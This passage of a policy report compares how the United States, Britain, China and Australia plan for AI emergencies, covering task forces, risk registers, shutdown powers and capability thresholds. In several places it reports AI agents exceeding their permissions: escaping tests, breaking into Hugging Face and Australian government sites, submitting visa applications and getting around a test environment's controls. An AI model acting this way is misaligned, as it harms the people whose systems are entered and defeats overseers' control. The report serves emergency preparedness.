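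- biological threats and other harmful uses of civilian technology;
- "model control and accountability", which should include agents that act outside their permitted limits.

These match the three kinds of emergency that a national plan most needs to cover, so the report could become the basis for that plan. But a risk report alone would leave most of the work undone, because someone also has to assign the tasks, and nobody did that after Exercise Alice.

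Before the task force had a charter, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The incident prompted the group's first "action". Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Michael is building the system companies will use to notify the government of incidents, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it is not yet clear what the leaders would do to a company that ignored the warning.

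The arrangement gives AI companies a senior group to talk to. According to Faisal, the task force and the companies had agreed by December to communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They also used their December meeting to calm public fears, after days of speculation that an AI breakthrough had made older encryption unsafe. The White House reported that both sides had repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". A quick joint statement like that would be valuable in a real emergency, when rumours spread fast. But an industry body is a poor substitute for direct contact, at any hour, with the engineer who can switch off an agent.

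Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts told him that without the agency the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. This is a striking change since June, because CISA leads or helps with five of the nine tasks in the executive order. Leaving CISA out may speed up decisions by keeping the group small, and the agency has lost many staff. Even so, water companies and hospitals already deal with CISA and are unlikely to contact the Director of National Intelligence instead.

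On 25 November, the administration itself used the language of a national plan. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. Newer systems should resist attacks better and be easier to repair, but someone still has to decide who takes charge when an attack succeeds.

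### Who would lead if it happened now

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI agent of unknown origin changes the pump settings at 60 small water companies, leaving a million people without safe water. Under the 2016 directive on cyber incidents, CISA would help the companies, the FBI would look for whoever was responsible, and Clayton's office would provide intelligence. The EPA, which works with water companies, would advise them on when the water was safe again. FEMA could deliver bottled water. The task force's leaders would be best placed to ask the six signatories whether one of them was running the agent.

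Each job in that list is assigned to someone, but the arrangements do not clearly put anyone in charge of all of them. The coordination group under the 2016 directive comes closest, but it covers only the cyber side. In the first hours, officials could lose time working out whether the incident was a cyberattack, a water emergency or an AI company's accident, much as NHS England and the health department did over WannaCry. The White House could remove most of that uncertainty with a one-page document naming one official to lead until the cause is known and another to keep the AI companies' phone numbers.

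Questions about funding and legal authority would cause further delay. FEMA's main legal tool, the Stafford Act, defines a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. Water made unsafe by hacked pumps may not fit this definition. The president could instead declare an "emergency", a looser category, but federal aid would then stop at $5 million unless the president found that more was needed and reported this to Congress. Presidents have interpreted the law broadly before. In 2020 Trump declared Covid-19 a major disaster in every state, although the definition does not mention disease. Federal supplies such as bottled water would therefore probably arrive, but lawyers might first have to debate whether the law allows it.

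Congress also created a $100 million fund in 2021 to help victims of significant cyber incidents. Divided among 60 water companies, that would be about $1.7 million each, enough to hire technicians and replace some equipment. If the same flaw affected 5,000 companies, each would get $20,000, which would pay for little.

The executive order adds little capacity of this kind. It relies on money that agencies already have, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It is also unclear how the government would pay for the security tools that the order promises to states and local authorities. The plan to hire more cybersecurity specialists could help, since small operators lack people more than anything else, but only if some of the specialists can travel to sites such as pumping stations.

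### Whether resilience excuses weak prevention

OpenAI's call for public resilience raises a question of fairness, because a company earns the revenue from its model while hospitals, water companies and taxpayers pay for most of the defences against its misuse. If the government also promises to deal with the damage, the company has less reason to spend money on preventing it, just as generous flood insurance gives people less reason to avoid building beside a river. Politicians may also be tempted to pay for backup systems instead of regulating a powerful industry, because it is easier.

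The American record in 2026 partly supports this concern. The June order uses public money to help find and repair software flaws but expressly creates no licence for the models that make those flaws easier to find. A few weeks after OpenAI asked the public to prepare for AI harms, its agents caused one that the company could have prevented by pausing a test.

Supporters of resilience reply that no safeguard stops every model or every attacker. The United States cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or enforce its rules on a developer in a country that ignores them. Attackers already use less advanced models, and cheap open ones contributed to the rise in attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November. Many of the defences also protect against ordinary criminals and faulty updates, so they are worth having regardless of the threat from AI.

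Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on how much of the harm passes through systems that companies control. Suppose there are 1,000 attempted attacks in a year, half using closed models, whose safeguards stop 90% of them, and half using open models with no safeguards. The safeguards would then stop 450 of the 1,000 attacks.

| | Attacks that get through | With perfect safeguards on closed models | With defences that stop half of what gets through |
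|---|---|---|---|
| Half the attackers use open models | 550 | 500 | 275 |
| All the attackers use closed models | 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the first case, even perfect safeguards would stop only 50 more attacks, while better defences at the hospitals would stop 275. In the second, the safeguards would stop more. Stricter safeguards may also push some attackers from closed models to open ones, which would move the country towards the first case.

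For fraud and hacking, the first case is probably the better guide, at least once open models have the abilities an attacker needs. An agent that escapes during testing is closer to the second. It runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can switch it off, and a better sandbox protects every possible victim at once. It would be unreasonable to ask thousands of companies like Hugging Face to spend heavily on defending themselves against OpenAI's tests while OpenAI ran them carelessly. There is therefore a good case for public resilience against misuse by outsiders, but a much weaker one for using it as a substitute for controls inside the companies.

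Governments can also make an industry pay for resilience. Operators of American nuclear power stations must have emergency plans, rehearse them with state and local authorities, and pay fees that fund FEMA's preparedness work in the surrounding areas. The licence that requires these plans also requires operators to meet strict safety rules at the plant, so planning for an accident has not excused them from preventing one.

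A fee on the largest AI developers could pay for technicians to patch small water companies' systems, or for exercises in which an AI company and a state government practise tracing an AI agent together. OpenAI's proposal would hold companies accountable for severe harms and rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, but it does not specify who would pay for the resilience strategy. Liability alone would be an unreliable source of money, since victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and payments would come years after the emergency. A fee would provide money in advance. However, it would miss foreign developers whose models Americans can download for free, so taxpayers would still cover part of the cost.

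## How Britain fits AI into its general emergency planning

Britain mostly plans for AI through a system it built for floods, power cuts, epidemics and terrorism, while the United States has created new bodies to deal with AI, such as Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force. The UK government's Resilience Action Plan (July 2025) calls the British approach "all hazards". Officials cannot predict exactly how a crisis will unfold, so they plan for particular risks but also maintain tools that help in most crises. For example, a hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm, a faulty switch or an AI agent has cut off its power.

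AI should be easy to add to Britain's emergency planning, since many of the tools already exist. But that planning starts from a list of sudden events, and the government does not count AI as one of them.

### One system for every hazard

Britain lists the risks it plans for in the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. Most of it appears in a public version, the National Risk Register, whose latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with 95 entries. Each entry has one lead department, which describes a reasonable worst case and estimates its likelihood and the harm it would do. Panels of experts then challenge the result. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials judge the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but of malicious threats over two, because threats change faster. Officials can also update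 the classified assessment several times a year, so they would not have to wait for a new edition of the register to plan for a new danger.

The lead department then prepares for the risk. The COBR Directorate in the Cabinet Office looks after the whole system and coordinates departments when several have to respond. The Cabinet Office says that in the year to mid-2026 the directorate supported the response to three winter storms, terrorist attacks in Manchester and Golders Green, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and the evacuation of British nationals from a ship with hantavirus. This is good evidence that Britain can coordinate responses to familiar emergencies, though in each case it was fairly clear from the start which services had to act.

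The Resilience Action Plan has three objectives for this Parliament: to assess continuously how resilient the country is, to help the whole of society prepare, and to strengthen the public bodies that respond. A report on its first year, published with the new register, lists what departments have done about each. Some of this work would help in an AI emergency, though it wasn't designed for one. For example, the government is upgrading a backup telephone system at 47 sites, which staff could rely on if an attack took down ordinary networks, as when WannaCry left hospitals without email. The government has also trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023.

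The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) concluded that the government "appears complacent" and that most plans are out of date. The committee's main criticism was that the plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, when several might happen at once or set each other off. It also found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks on resilience, most of which do not connect with the others. Both criticisms matter for AI because a flaw in widely used software could affect hospitals, water companies and banks at the same time, and each has a different lead department with its own plan.

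### What the government has tested and published

In 2026, officials used a National Capabilities Assessment to check whether the government could carry out its plans. They turned the reasonable worst cases into a common set of planning assumptions about what the country might have to cope with, then judged whether each of 23 response capabilities would be enough. For the first time, a dedicated team "red-teamed" the assessment, looking for weaknesses as a sceptical opponent would. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, supported the work.

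This is an improvement on the years before Covid-19, when the Cabinet Office did not know how prepared other departments were. But the public account of the assessment is a single paragraph. In it, the Cabinet Office says that 23 capabilities were assessed, mentions the red team and says the government is "actively addressing the systemic findings". It does not name or rate the capabilities, or describe any of the findings.

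Keeping the ratings secret is reasonable, because they could show an attacker where the country is weakest, but there seems to be less reason to keep the names secret. The Cabinet Office has published the topics of a parallel assessment of local emergency planners, which include cyber incidents, telecommunications, water supply and excess deaths. A similar list for central government would at least let outsiders see whether anyone had assessed its ability to trace an AI agent, reach the company that runs it or isolate a data centre.

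A good rating could also be misleading. A department might be rated well for cyber incidents because it can restore hospital computers after a ransomware attack, even if nobody there knows whom to call at an AI company in California. The assessment only measures readiness for scenarios officials have written down, so it cannot reveal that a department is unprepared for one they left out.

Outside experts might notice such a gap. The government has promised panels of such experts to examine its plans for the most severe emergencies, and ran a pilot in December 2025. In June 2026 it told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the panels will read the plans, interview officials and recommend improvements to the Cabinet Office and the lead department. An early panel on an AI emergency would cost little and not require the government to publish anything sensitive.

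### Where AI sits

The government has classed AI as a chronic risk since the 2023 register, as Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reported at the time. Chronic risks now have a separate assessment, the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them under seven themes, including technology, the environment and biosecurity. It assesses AI alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, which cause harm over years.

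In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say yes or no. He said that officials keep all the register's scenarios under review, that the register already mentions AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department had its own AI risk register, which included loss of control.

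The July edition of the National Risk Register added seven risks, according to the Cabinet Office's press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). The official guide also describes seven, but it leaves out an attack on police systems that the press release includes, so the two documents together cover eight.

| New risk | How AI might contribute |
|---|---|
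| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | Helping an attacker break into a data centre; an escaped agent could do the same |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | Little directly, but AI services would fail along with everything else the site runs |
| Digital resilience failure, such as a faulty software update | Finding so many flaws that operators hurry their patches |
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | Searching for pumps that an attacker can reach online |
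| Cyberattack on police systems | Helping an attacker break in |
| Interference in democracy | Producing fake recordings of politicians |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | Little directly |
| Accidental damage to the gas network | Little directly |

Several of these are serious. The guide's chart, for example, gives digital resilience failure a 5–25% chance of happening within five years and a "significant" impact, one grade below catastrophic. Such an outage could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

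None of the eight is loss of control, although some could describe its effects. If an AI agent escaped from a foreign company's test and spread through a British data centre holding the records of 20 hospitals, officials could use the plan for a cyberattack on data infrastructure. That plan should help the hospitals work without their records, but it would be less useful for finding out whose agent it was, deciding whether to shut the data centre, or checking whether the agent had already copied itself elsewhere.

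### What follows from calling AI chronic

Chronic risks also need a strong response, but the UK government keeps them separate from acute risks because, it argues, they usually require changing policy early, before they lead to an emergency. Climate change, for instance, needs policies that last for decades, while the floods it makes more frequent need an emergency plan. On this view, AI also needs long-term policy, while a cyberattack that it makes easier needs an emergency plan.

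Officials are also supposed to account for AI in every emergency plan it affects. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for a risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, could make the event worse. For example, a department planning for a biological attack should consider whether AI would let a less skilled attacker succeed. The rule makes sense for familiar threats that AI makes stronger, and it avoids a separate AI plan that duplicates parts of many others.

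This approach works less well for an event that would not happen without AI. The government promises that a lead department will plan for every risk in the classified assessment, but it makes no such promise for chronic risks. Without its own entry, an escaped agent has no reasonable worst case, so the planning assumptions do not cover it and the National Capabilities Assessment has no scenario to test. The government leaves a few sensitive risks out of the public register, so the classified assessment might contain an AI scenario. But when Jarvis wanted to show that officials had considered loss of control, he cited another department's register, which suggests that the classified assessment contains no such scenario.

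AI also seems to fit the UK government's definition of acute risks as "discrete, time bound events that require a sudden emergency response". The break-in at Hugging Face was such an event. AI can be both a chronic and an acute risk, just as the government treats climate change as chronic and floods as acute. The chronic entry could continue to cover jobs, public trust and the slow spread of deepfakes, which are the AI problems that the Cabinet Office discusses in its 2026 report. The register could also add an acute entry for loss of control.

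Officials could hardly score such an entry, which is the best argument against it. They have no long record of escaped agents, and the technology changes too fast for a five-year estimate to mean much. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling at the pace AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 34-fold in two years and about 7,000-fold in five. Officials could partly address this by assessing the risk over two years, as they already do for malicious threats, and reviewing the entry every few months. They could use the two-year period even though an escaped agent may have no malicious person behind it. A rough score would still be more useful than none, because an entry makes one department responsible for a plan.

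The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants more than a new entry. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, summarises its report of September 2025, which describes Britain's reliance on voluntary commitments from AI companies as "imperfect and fragile". It proposes a framework for AI incidents modelled on the country's approach to biological security, with four aims:

- **Anticipation.** The government gets information about threats from frontier AI and uses it to assess risks and write scenarios.
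- **Prevention.** Public bodies and companies take proportionate steps against the threats they know about.
- **Preparation.** The government regularly tests the country's readiness, with leading AI companies taking part.
- **Response.** Ministers have strong legal powers to direct AI companies during an acute incident.

The Centre also wants a national AI security strategy. The biological security strategy is a good model because its yearly progress reports let anyone see which parts are unfinished. No similar report shows whether the country could trace an AI agent.

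### The October measures and the question of who leads

On 12 October 2026 the government moved closer to the Centre's position. The Cabinet Office said that the NCSC and AISI had begun to work out how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government acknowledged that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It also extended the pilots in which departments used AI to find flaws in their own systems, and promised to look at how organisations could report near misses.

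The government will also consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI-related risks, and the government names loss of control as one of them. The bill covers operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

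Within eight months, the government had gone from pointing to a departmental register to preparing for an incident with an AI agent. AI was still labelled a chronic risk, but that no longer stopped officials from planning. Much of the announcement is still a promise to explore options, and the search for software flaws is its only measure with published results. There is good evidence that the government takes the risk from agents seriously, but almost no evidence that it could handle an incident involving them.

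It is also harder to tell who would be in charge than it was in February. On 20 July Prime Minister Andy Burnham made Narayan the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet and broke up the science and technology department (Verdantix, *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, 2026). Its work went to an enlarged business department, the culture department and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Four days later Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, became chair of an AI Taskforce that reports directly to Burnham and has taken over responsibility for AISI. It is unclear which office now keeps the AI risk register that Jarvis had relied on.

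On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. This should help settle disputes between departments because, as prime minister, he can overrule any of them, which the health secretary could not do before Covid-19. The committee could decide in advance, for example, whether protecting patients or preserving evidence comes first. It cannot direct the response in the first hours of an incident, because ministers would need time to assemble.

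In the 20-hospital case, the health department would look after patients, the NCSC would investigate the break-in and AISI would try to understand the agent. Another department would deal with the data centre, and the COBR Directorate would coordinate them all. These roles are sensible, but the October announcement does not name a lead department for incidents caused by an AI agent. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had already complained in March that unclear responsibilities made national security policy hard to scrutinise, and that the science and technology department had declined to send a minister to its inquiry. It asked the government to name publicly the ministers responsible for each commitment in the National Security Strategy. The government replied that it had assigned lead and supporting departments internally, but did not offer to publish the list.

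The Cabinet Office planned to publish new guidance for lead departments in autumn 2026, which would be a natural place to settle the matter. Another model is the "War Books", classified plans for how each department would respond to an attack on the country, which the government is now updating for the first time since 2004. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes the Second World War version, which gave every department checklists, staffing rosters and step-by-step instructions. A few pages of similar instructions for dealing with an escaped AI agent, including a duty officer's phone number at each large AI company, would probably save more time than another strategy document.

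Officials would then have to rehearse these plans. In 2027 the government will hold a home defence exercise, Operation Albiston Shadow, in which ministers and hundreds of officials will practise responding to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation. The exact scenario is classified, so it may or may not involve AI. The Government Office for Science also published five AI scenarios in July 2026, but they are meant for testing policies (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). An emergency exercise needs a narrower scenario, such as a data centre manager calling at night to ask whether to shut the site down. In December, the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) still described readiness as something Burnham's government had to achieve.

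### Whether ministers could order a shutdown

Views differ on whether the government could legally give orders in a crisis. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The Cabinet Office considers the main emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, broadly "fit for purpose", although a review of it is due to report in March 2027. Both are partly right, because the Act gives ministers very wide powers but only once a situation has become serious.

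Part 2 of the Act allows emergency regulations. These are temporary laws that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating property and banning activities. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can do so alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Three conditions apply:

1. An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
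2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it.
3. The need for them is urgent.

An emergency can be an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to welfare includes deaths, injuries and the disruption of health services, water, energy, money, transport or communications. It counts whatever its cause, so if an AI agent cut off 20 hospitals from their records, that would probably qualify as an emergency, just as it would if a flood did it.

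The table shows what ministers could probably order if the three conditions were met. How much an order would achieve depends on where the model is running.

| What is running | What ministers could probably order | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| An agent on servers in a British data centre | Disconnecting the servers or the whole site | The hospitals may depend on the same site |
| A model that a company runs from Britain | Stopping it or restricting who can use it | A milder measure might be enough, which would make the order unnecessary |
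| A model that a company runs from abroad | Blocking access to it from Britain | The model keeps running, and the company may ignore the order |
| An open-weight model that people have downloaded | Banning its use | Nobody can find every copy |

The third row describes a serious weakness for Britain, because American companies develop most of the leading closed models and can run them from outside Britain. For those models, a prompt call to the US government or the company would probably achieve more than a British regulation.

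The other weakness is timing. An escaped agent is easiest to stop before it threatens anything vital, but it is also easy to overlook at that stage. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met the first condition, since no essential service failed. The Act also gives ministers no standing power to question AI companies until an emergency is at least imminent. The Centre's proposals would fill this gap by requiring companies to report serious incidents, and by letting the government demand information from them, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in a crisis. The power to demand information may be the most valuable, because without it officials might not know they had a reason to use the others.

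Ministers would also have little experience of using emergency regulations. They did not use Part 2 even during Covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Act of Parliament. Mason reports a widespread view that the powers are inadequate for war, and the Lords committee wants resilience laws updated more generally.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers direct the organisations it regulates, including large data centres, to act against a cyber threat to national security. Ministers could then deal with the data centre in the example without declaring an emergency. But the bill would not clearly reach an AI developer that runs its models elsewhere, a gap the government could close as it considers changes to the bill.

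### What stops ministers from misusing these powers

A power to switch off a model is also a power to silence it. Millions of people now get information from chatbots, and a government facing a difficult election might be tempted to shut one down on the pretext that it was spreading panic. The 2004 Act contains several protections against this:

- The regulations must be in proportion to the emergency, and courts can strike them down if they breach human rights.
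- They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them.
- They expire after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.
- They cannot amend the Human Rights Act or the rules in Part 2 itself, ban strikes or force anyone into military service.
- The heaviest prison sentence for disobeying them is three months.

These protections are strong against a long abuse of power but weaker against a short one. If ministers forced a chatbot offline five days before an election, the chatbot would return too late for the vote, even if a court or Parliament eventually ruled against the government. The light penalties also have a drawback, because a large company might risk them rather than comply, although ministers could then order a network operator to disconnect the company.

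A separate power for AI incidents could be quicker and harder to abuse. For instance, a named official could order a company to pause an AI agent for 48 hours if there was evidence that the agent had entered someone else's computers without permission. Only a judge could extend the pause. The government would have to publish its reasons, and it would have to compensate the company if the evidence turned out to be wrong. The order would apply only to that agent, not to the company's public chatbot, so it would be of little use for silencing critics. The threshold could also be much lower than for closing a data centre, because a pause would do far less damage.

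The Centre expected its proposed emergency powers to be part of a British AI bill. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter, so the changes to the cyber bill are probably the earliest chance to create the powers.

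## China and Australia on naming AI in national emergency plans

Britain classes AI as a chronic risk, which keeps it off the country's list of sudden emergencies. China's main emergency plan has named AI since February 2025. In December 2025, Australia decided to handle major AI incidents under a crisis framework that covers every kind of emergency. China's approach is closer to Australia's than it looks, because the Chinese plan mentions AI only once and does not put anyone in charge of it.

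### What the Chinese plan says

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued the National Emergency Response Plan (*国家突发事件总体应急预案*), which replaced a plan from 2005. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order such as terrorism. Cybersecurity and data security incidents count as accidents, along with factory explosions and oil spills. The plan does not list AI under any of the four categories, but includes it later in a long list of things for officials to monitor, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases, data security and unusual movements in financial markets.

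The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis and says that the plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster. This overstates what is in the plan's text. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from early 2025, was more accurate. It placed AI among the risks that officials should monitor and noted that detailed measures for frontier AI had yet to appear.

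The distinction matters because the plan assigns responsibility by type of emergency, and no body has the lead for AI. The Ministry of Emergency Management handles industrial accidents and natural disasters, the health commission handles epidemics, the police ministry handles threats to public order, and the environment ministry handles pollution. The Party's cyberspace office handles cyber, data and information security. It shares its staff with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

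Suppose an AI agent run by a company in Hangzhou got into the controls of chemical plants in five provinces, and one plant leaked. The cyberspace office could claim the lead because of the break-in, the Ministry of Emergency Management because of the accident, and the environment ministry because of the leak. Provincial governments, which would know how to evacuate a town, normally command the response to serious emergencies. When several provinces are involved, their governments either work together or hand over to the central government. The plan also requires any organisation involved in an emergency to act at once and report honestly to local officials, so the company should alert officials in Hangzhou if it knew what its agent had done. If it didn't know, the plan gives no office the job of finding out whose agent it was.

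Two general rules in the plan would suit AI well. Officials must immediately report an event that could become serious, even if it does not yet meet the threshold for a serious emergency. They should also raise the response level decisively for unlikely but extreme events. An escaped AI agent that has not yet caused damage is a good candidate for both. However, the plan leaves the conditions for each of its four response levels to specialised plans. China has had such a plan for cybersecurity incidents since 2017 but appears to have none for AI.

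### Binding law and voluntary guidance

The plan is part of the "One Plan, Three Systems" structure that China built after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The "One Plan" is a hierarchy of emergency plans, from the central government down to counties and companies. The three systems are the organisations that manage emergencies, the procedures they follow and the laws that give them authority. The main law is the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), or Emergency Response Law, whose latest version took effect on 1 November 2024 (Wei, 2024, *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*). It grades most emergencies into four levels of severity and divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding.

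In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, applied the same structure to generative AI. Under its guide, companies should form an incident response team, write plans for different kinds of incident, hold drills, and then monitor their services with automatic alerts. When an incident occurs, the team judges its severity, activates the matching plan, investigates, restores the service and tests it. Companies must report serious incidents immediately and minor ones in routine reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The December 2024 draft called the four severity levels particularly severe, severe, moderate and general.

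The guide was written mainly with chatbots in mind. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide has ten categories of incident, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks incidents partly by how important the service is and how much business it loses. One recommended precaution, a library of forbidden keywords, would not help much against an AI agent operating inside a chemical plant.

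*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and other Chinese texts. The table sorts the main ones by legal force.

| Text | Latest version | Force | What it adds for an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | June 2024 | Law | Phases and severity levels for emergencies in general |
| Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Law | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
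| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Regulation | Registration and a security assessment before some public services launch |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Instruction to officials | Monitoring of AI security, with no lead body |
| Basic Security Requirements | April 2025 | Recommended standard | Tests for 31 risks, and plans for security emergencies |
| Emergency response guide | September 2025 | Guidance | Incident categories, reporting and drills |
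| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2025 | Guidance | Recognises loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction |

The texts with the most legal force cover AI emergencies the least, and the only one in the table that discusses loss of control is voluntary. In China, though, "voluntary" can be misleading, because companies in practice have to meet the recommended standard before they offer a model to the public, and guidance often becomes a rule later.

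### Developments since the April 2025 Politburo session

In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, that China should build "systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Official descriptions of the danger have since become much more specific. The governance framework of September 2025 describes an AI system that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. These tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

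Chinese regulators had some practice early in 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Zhang and colleagues say the regulators acted swiftly and before any catastrophe. But the regulators were telling the state's own staff to stop using a program, which is far easier than stopping an agent that is already spreading through other people's computers.

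The emergency services seem to have changed less. In June 2026 the State Council published a plan for modernising the emergency response system by 2030. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) summarises the plan's aims as workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief, and does not mention AI risks.

In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, closer coordination between departments, and faster work on AI laws (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). This was 17 months after Xi's speech, so it seems China still lacked such a platform, a central part of what Xi had asked for.

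Chen wrote mostly about hostile people using AI, for example to spread political rumours, steal data or attack critical infrastructure. China also has reason to prepare for accidents with its own models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AISI.

### The proposal for capability thresholds

Zhang and colleagues argue that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and that its preparations for catastrophe "remain underdeveloped". They propose that the state require every frontier AI developer to have a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company will test for, which results would cross a threshold, and the precautions it will then take. For example, a company could commit that if a model takes over a simulated hospital network without help,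 it will not give the public access to the model until it has added filters against hacking and better protection for the model's weights.

China could add this to its existing registration process. Companies must pass a security assessment and then register many public AI services with regulators. Under the proposal, a company would also have to submit its safety policy, with several thresholds set above its current model's abilities, and pass tests for catastrophic risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed suitable tests. An early draft of the assessment standard, from February 2024, already included instructions for companies to watch for models that could copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons.

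Companies' record on voluntary commitments is a good reason to make this compulsory. Three Chinese companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, but by December 2025 none of them had, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Companies can also drop commitments after publishing them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its commitment to pause development from its policy.

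A company would need to run the tests and act on the results before publishing a model's weights. This timing would matter more in China than in most countries, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and their developers cannot recall them after release.

The proposal covers only the first two of the four phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They also suggest some fire escapes, including direct channels between developers and officials, arrangements for cloud companies to watch for AI systems copying themselves and cut off their hardware, and regular exercises based on past incidents. An emergency planner would need these measures most, but they are the least developed part of the paper. Thresholds would still help a planner decide which emergency to rehearse next. For example, if three companies report that their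 models are close to the hospital-hacking threshold, the health commission should start rehearsing for an attack on hospitals without waiting for a fourth company to report.

### Australia's framework and its first AI incident

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework is the country's general policy for emergencies. For each hazard, it names a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan. In a cyber incident, the cybersecurity minister leads, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates and officials follow the Australian Cyber Response Plan. The National Coordination Mechanism brings in other agencies, companies and experts as needed.

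According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the chapter on risks in Australia's National AI Plan, the government will handle major AI incidents under existing arrangements and will "consider" how AI harms fit into the framework. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute to test models, monitor harms and share its findings with ministers and regulators. The institute could help identify a model that was causing trouble, but its mission is advisory and it would not command a response.

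In February 2026, an article in The Strategist predicted that without a dedicated plan, officials would treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident. Australia defines a cyber incident as one that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that teaches someone to make a biological weapon affects none of these, so cyber officials would be the wrong people to lead the response. The article called for adding AI to the framework as its own category, with a plan that specifies who can restrict a model or isolate a system, and how to reach foreign companies and governments.

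Four months later an OpenAI agent got into Australian government websites, including one that reports statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has called this unintentional. The government commissioned a review in September, after the company told it about the incident. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found that Australia had well-designed and tested processes for malicious cyberattacks, but that they were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new in any important way, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy, regulation or other departments. The review also found the timing and manner of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate.

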